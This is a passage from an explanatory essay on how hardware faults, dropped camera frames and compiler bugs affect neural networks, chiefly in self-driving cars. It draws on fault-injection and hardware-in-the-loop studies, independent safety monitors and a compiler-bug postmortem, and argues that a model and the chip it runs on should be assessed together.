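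| Flipped bits | When the fault began | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0% |
| Harmful | Random | 80.5% |
| Harmful | At a vulnerable moment | 85.5% |

Timing made less difference here than in the tests by Jha and colleagues. A likely reason is that a wrong weight stays until a vulnerable moment arrives, while a brief error has to coincide with one. The random starting times were also already fairly dangerous, because they fell when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

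The random tests flipped only sign bits, not the far more dangerous top exponent bit, so their result is less reassuring than it looks. The 80.5 and 85.5 per cent figures come from deliberately chosen flips and do not indicate how often a random fault would cause an accident. ECC would also normally catch two flipped bits. A human driver has to supervise OpenPilot and might prevent some of these accidents, which happened on average five to seven seconds after the fault.

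### Tests on real driving computers

Hardware-in-the-loop tests run the driving software on the kind of computer a car would carry, connected to a simulator. They include the real chip's delays, which a pure simulation does not. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report such tests on NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Their driving system had separate programs for perception, planning and control, and they flipped bits in the registers each program used.

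Faults in perception did the least harm and faults in control the most. Perception errors pass through planning and control, which may correct them, while control errors go straight to the throttle, brakes and steering. The perception program is a large neural network and the controller is a short conventional program, so the network was not the weakest part of the system. But the tests injected the same number of faults into each program, whereas a random fault is more likely to hit perception, which does far more computation.

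The manoeuvre mattered as well. The table shows how often the car completed its task when the system lost some of its camera frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 10% of frames lost |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |

These tests imitate delayed sensor data rather than wrong calculations, although a chip that briefly hangs could have a similar effect. A carmaker that tested only how the car follows other vehicles would greatly underestimate the risk during overtaking.

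The driving studies support the claim that some changed decisions cause harm, but also show that the share can be very small. Most brief, random errors disappear before they affect the car's path. Errors that persist, occur close to the controls or coincide with a small safety margin are more dangerous. How long an error persists depends partly on the chip, and whether the car can tolerate it depends on the rest of the software, so neither can be determined from the network's weights.

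### Are ordinary mistakes the greater danger?

Neural networks make far more mistakes in ordinary operation than hardware faults cause, so a critic could conclude that developers should improve the model first and address the chip later.

Laskar and colleagues reply that mistakes caused by hardware faults are more dangerous. They counted a mistake as safety-critical if the network confused a person, vehicle, large animal or large structure with something that a self-driving car should react to differently. Mistaking a bus for an albatross is therefore safety-critical, while mistaking it for a taxi is not.

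Their summary states that up to 40 per cent of fault-induced mistakes were safety-critical, compared with about 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Both figures are shares of wrong answers, not of all faults or all images. The first is one of the highest values for faults and the second is one of the lowest for ordinary mistakes, and the difference between the averages is smaller.

| Image collection | Critical share of fault-induced mistakes | Ratio to the share among ordinary mistakes | Implied critical share of ordinary mistakes |
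|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 26% | 4.1 | about 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37% | 2.3 | about 16% |

When a neural network makes an ordinary mistake, it usually confuses similar objects, such as by labeling a minivan as a taxi. Hardware faults produce stranger errors. In one network, ten faults changed the label of a police van, and six of those changed it to "tench", a kind of fish.

The faulty networks' wrong answers seem to have been almost random. About 30 per cent of the ImageNet pictures in the test showed a safety-critical object. If a fault replaced the label with a random one, slightly under 30 per cent of the mistakes would be critical, which is close to the measured 26 per cent. The share of mistakes that are critical therefore depends heavily on what the pictures show, and it could be much higher in a street full of pedestrians.

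Some of these mistakes may also be easy to catch. The tench is the first category in ImageNet's standard list, and some software returns the first category when all the scores are "not a number". A simple check for "not a number" scores would reveal these otherwise silent errors.

However, a fourfold difference in severity is far too small to offset the difference in frequency. Suppose a classifier processes ten images a second, is wrong on a quarter of them, and 6 per cent of its mistakes are critical. It makes about 540 critical mistakes an hour. If its chip has 1,000 FIT of raw faults, 2 per cent of which change an answer, and 26 per cent of those changes are critical, the chip adds about 5 FIT, or one critical mistake in roughly 22,000 years. A network for driving would be far more accurate than this classifier, but its ordinary mistakes could still far outnumber those caused by hardware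 faults.

A better reply is that some wrong answers are more likely to cause accidents than others. Developers can find ordinary mistakes by testing the model on healthy hardware, and they design the car to cope with a single misread image. A persistent hardware fault can corrupt image after image, and it can affect several of the car's functions if they share a chip. Ordinary mistakes can persist too, for example when a network cannot recognise a certain kind of vehicle from any angle, so this reply does not show that hardware faults are the greater danger.

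How much the hardware matters therefore depends on how good the rest of the system is. If ordinary mistakes cause dangerous failures at 1,000 FIT, switching from chip A to chip B reduces the total only from 1,020 to 1,005. If better models and sensors bring the ordinary rate down to 10 FIT, the same switch halves the total, from 30 to 15. The objection is a good reason to fix a poor model first, but it does not justify leaving the chip out when assessing a good one.

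### Can the hardware be certified separately?

A chip maker can limit the risk without knowing anything about the model, by assuming that every undetected fault causes harm. Suppose a chip has 1,000 FIT of raw faults, and its safety mechanisms detect 99.2 per cent of them in time. That leaves at most 8 FIT, which is within a budget of 10 FIT whatever network the chip runs. This is consistent with the five-step argument, whose conclusion is about evidence on the model alone.

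Detecting so many faults is expensive. Running two copies of the hardware in lockstep can do it, but this doubles the circuitry. A designer who wants to avoid that expense has to rely on the network to mask some of the faults, and the share it masks depends on the combination of network and chip. Certifying the network and the chip separately is therefore sound as long as the certification doesn't rely on the network's resilience. If it does, someone has to test that resilience with the errors the chip produces.

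A second system that checks the first can reduce the need for joint testing. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which a separate safety channel monitors the main driving system. If the two channels work differently enough, the same fault is unlikely to cause errors in both. A full second perception system needs a lot of computing power, so the paper proposes a lightweight monitor that can run on safety-certified hardware. In the paper's tests, the monitor reliably detected dangerously large errors in speed and position.

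If such a monitor catches 90 per cent of chip A's critical errors, the rate falls from 20 to 2 FIT and the network passes. But that percentage also depends on what the errors look like. A monitor that detects large position errors may miss one that stays just below its threshold for a long time.

The monitor also has to be independent of the main system. Zhao and colleagues observed that corrupted weights could delay or suppress OpenPilot's hazard warnings as well as distort its driving, so a warning that relies on the same faulty network offers little protection. Even if the main system and the monitor are certified separately, someone has to check that they don't share a chip, memory or power supply whose failure could disable both.

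### The cost of testing every combination

Joint testing takes time, and a manufacturer may have to repeat it when the chip, the model or the software changes. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate the time for a series of hardware-in-the-loop tests as

T = 0.2R + 12K

hours, where R is the number of runs and K the number of fault types. Each run takes 12 minutes, and an engineer needs 12 hours to prepare each type of fault. With 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, the total is 440 hours. Their tool uses a language model to write the test scenarios and would cut the total to about 203 hours. These are estimates rather than measured times.

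A thousand runs are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 faults cause harm, a tester would need about 300,000 runs with no harmful outcomes. At 12 minutes each, these would take almost seven years on one test rig, or 25 days on a hundred. Yuan and Kurdahi put the hardware cost of a rig at under $5,000, so a large carmaker could afford a hundred, but a small robotics company perhaps could not.

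Automatically generated tests can save work, but they don't replace precise measurements. The scenarios from FaultGene ranked the manoeuvres in the same order of difficulty as the hand-made ones, so a designer can use the ranking to find weak points. A safety budget, however, requires the actual completion rate, which differed between the two sets. With a tenth of the camera frames missing, the car completed 62.3 per cent of the generated overtaking tests and only 54.6 per cent of the hand-made ones.

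Assessing the model and hardware together also presents practical obstacles. Jha and colleagues could not inject GPU faults into Baidu's driving software because their tool needed a different version of NVIDIA's software, which they could not fix without the vendor's help. An update can also change several things at once. Between the two versions of OpenPilot that Zhao and colleagues tested, the developers redesigned the network and switched its weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Deliberately chosen bit flips still caused forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of runs with the new version, but the researchers used fewer scenarios for this test, so the results can't be used to tell whether the update made the system safer.

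A manufacturer does not have to repeat every test after every change. If chip makers published the error patterns of their products, as Tung and colleagues did for a simulated GPU, model developers could do most of the work without the real chip and use it only to confirm the most important results. This would still be a joint assessment because it combines information about the model and the chip, but it would depend on chip makers disclosing data that they often treat as confidential.

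The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a fault could cause. A beam test may be justified if a flipped bit could make a system miss a pedestrian, but not if it would only change a film recommendation. Where joint testing is too expensive, a designer can assume that the network masks no faults and choose a chip with stronger fault detection.

### Different answers from healthy chips

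The same weights can produce different outputs on different platforms even when no hardware is faulty, because the platforms may round differently or store intermediate results in different formats.

Suppose a language model gives two possible next words the scores 4.100 and 4.105. With 32-bit numbers, the software chooses the second word. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so both scores round to 4.09375. The software may then break the tie by choosing the first word, which can change the rest of the answer.

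Geissler and colleagues saw a related effect in their fault-injection tests. Infinite and "not a number" values appeared at slightly different rates on CPUs and GPUs, and the rate on the GPU also changed with the number of images processed together. They attribute this to optimisations in the GPU's arithmetic. Injecting the same faults into the same network can therefore give slightly different results on another platform.

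Most rounding differences are harmless, because they matter only when two options are almost tied. Errors in a compiler, the program that translates a model's operations into instructions for a chip, can be more serious. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 by Anthropic, describes such a case. The company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. On Google's TPUs, some steps in choosing the next token used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. The steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. A change meant to fix this exposed a compiler bug that made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return wrong results for certain batch sizes.

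The weights were correct throughout, and Anthropic's usual evaluations did not reveal the problem, but users noticed that the answers had got worse. The company replaced the fast method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Anyone able to tamper with the chips, compilers or servers could also change a model's behaviour without altering its weights.

These cases support assessing model and hardware together, however often hardware faults occur. A compiler bug can affect every chip of one type at the same time, while a particle strike affects only one. Compiler bugs also take much less effort to look for. A developer can run the same prompts on every platform, compare the scores as well as the final text, and repeat the comparison after each software update. If a model's safety depends on refusing certain requests, the prompts should include those requests, because the model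 may refuse them on one platform but not on another.
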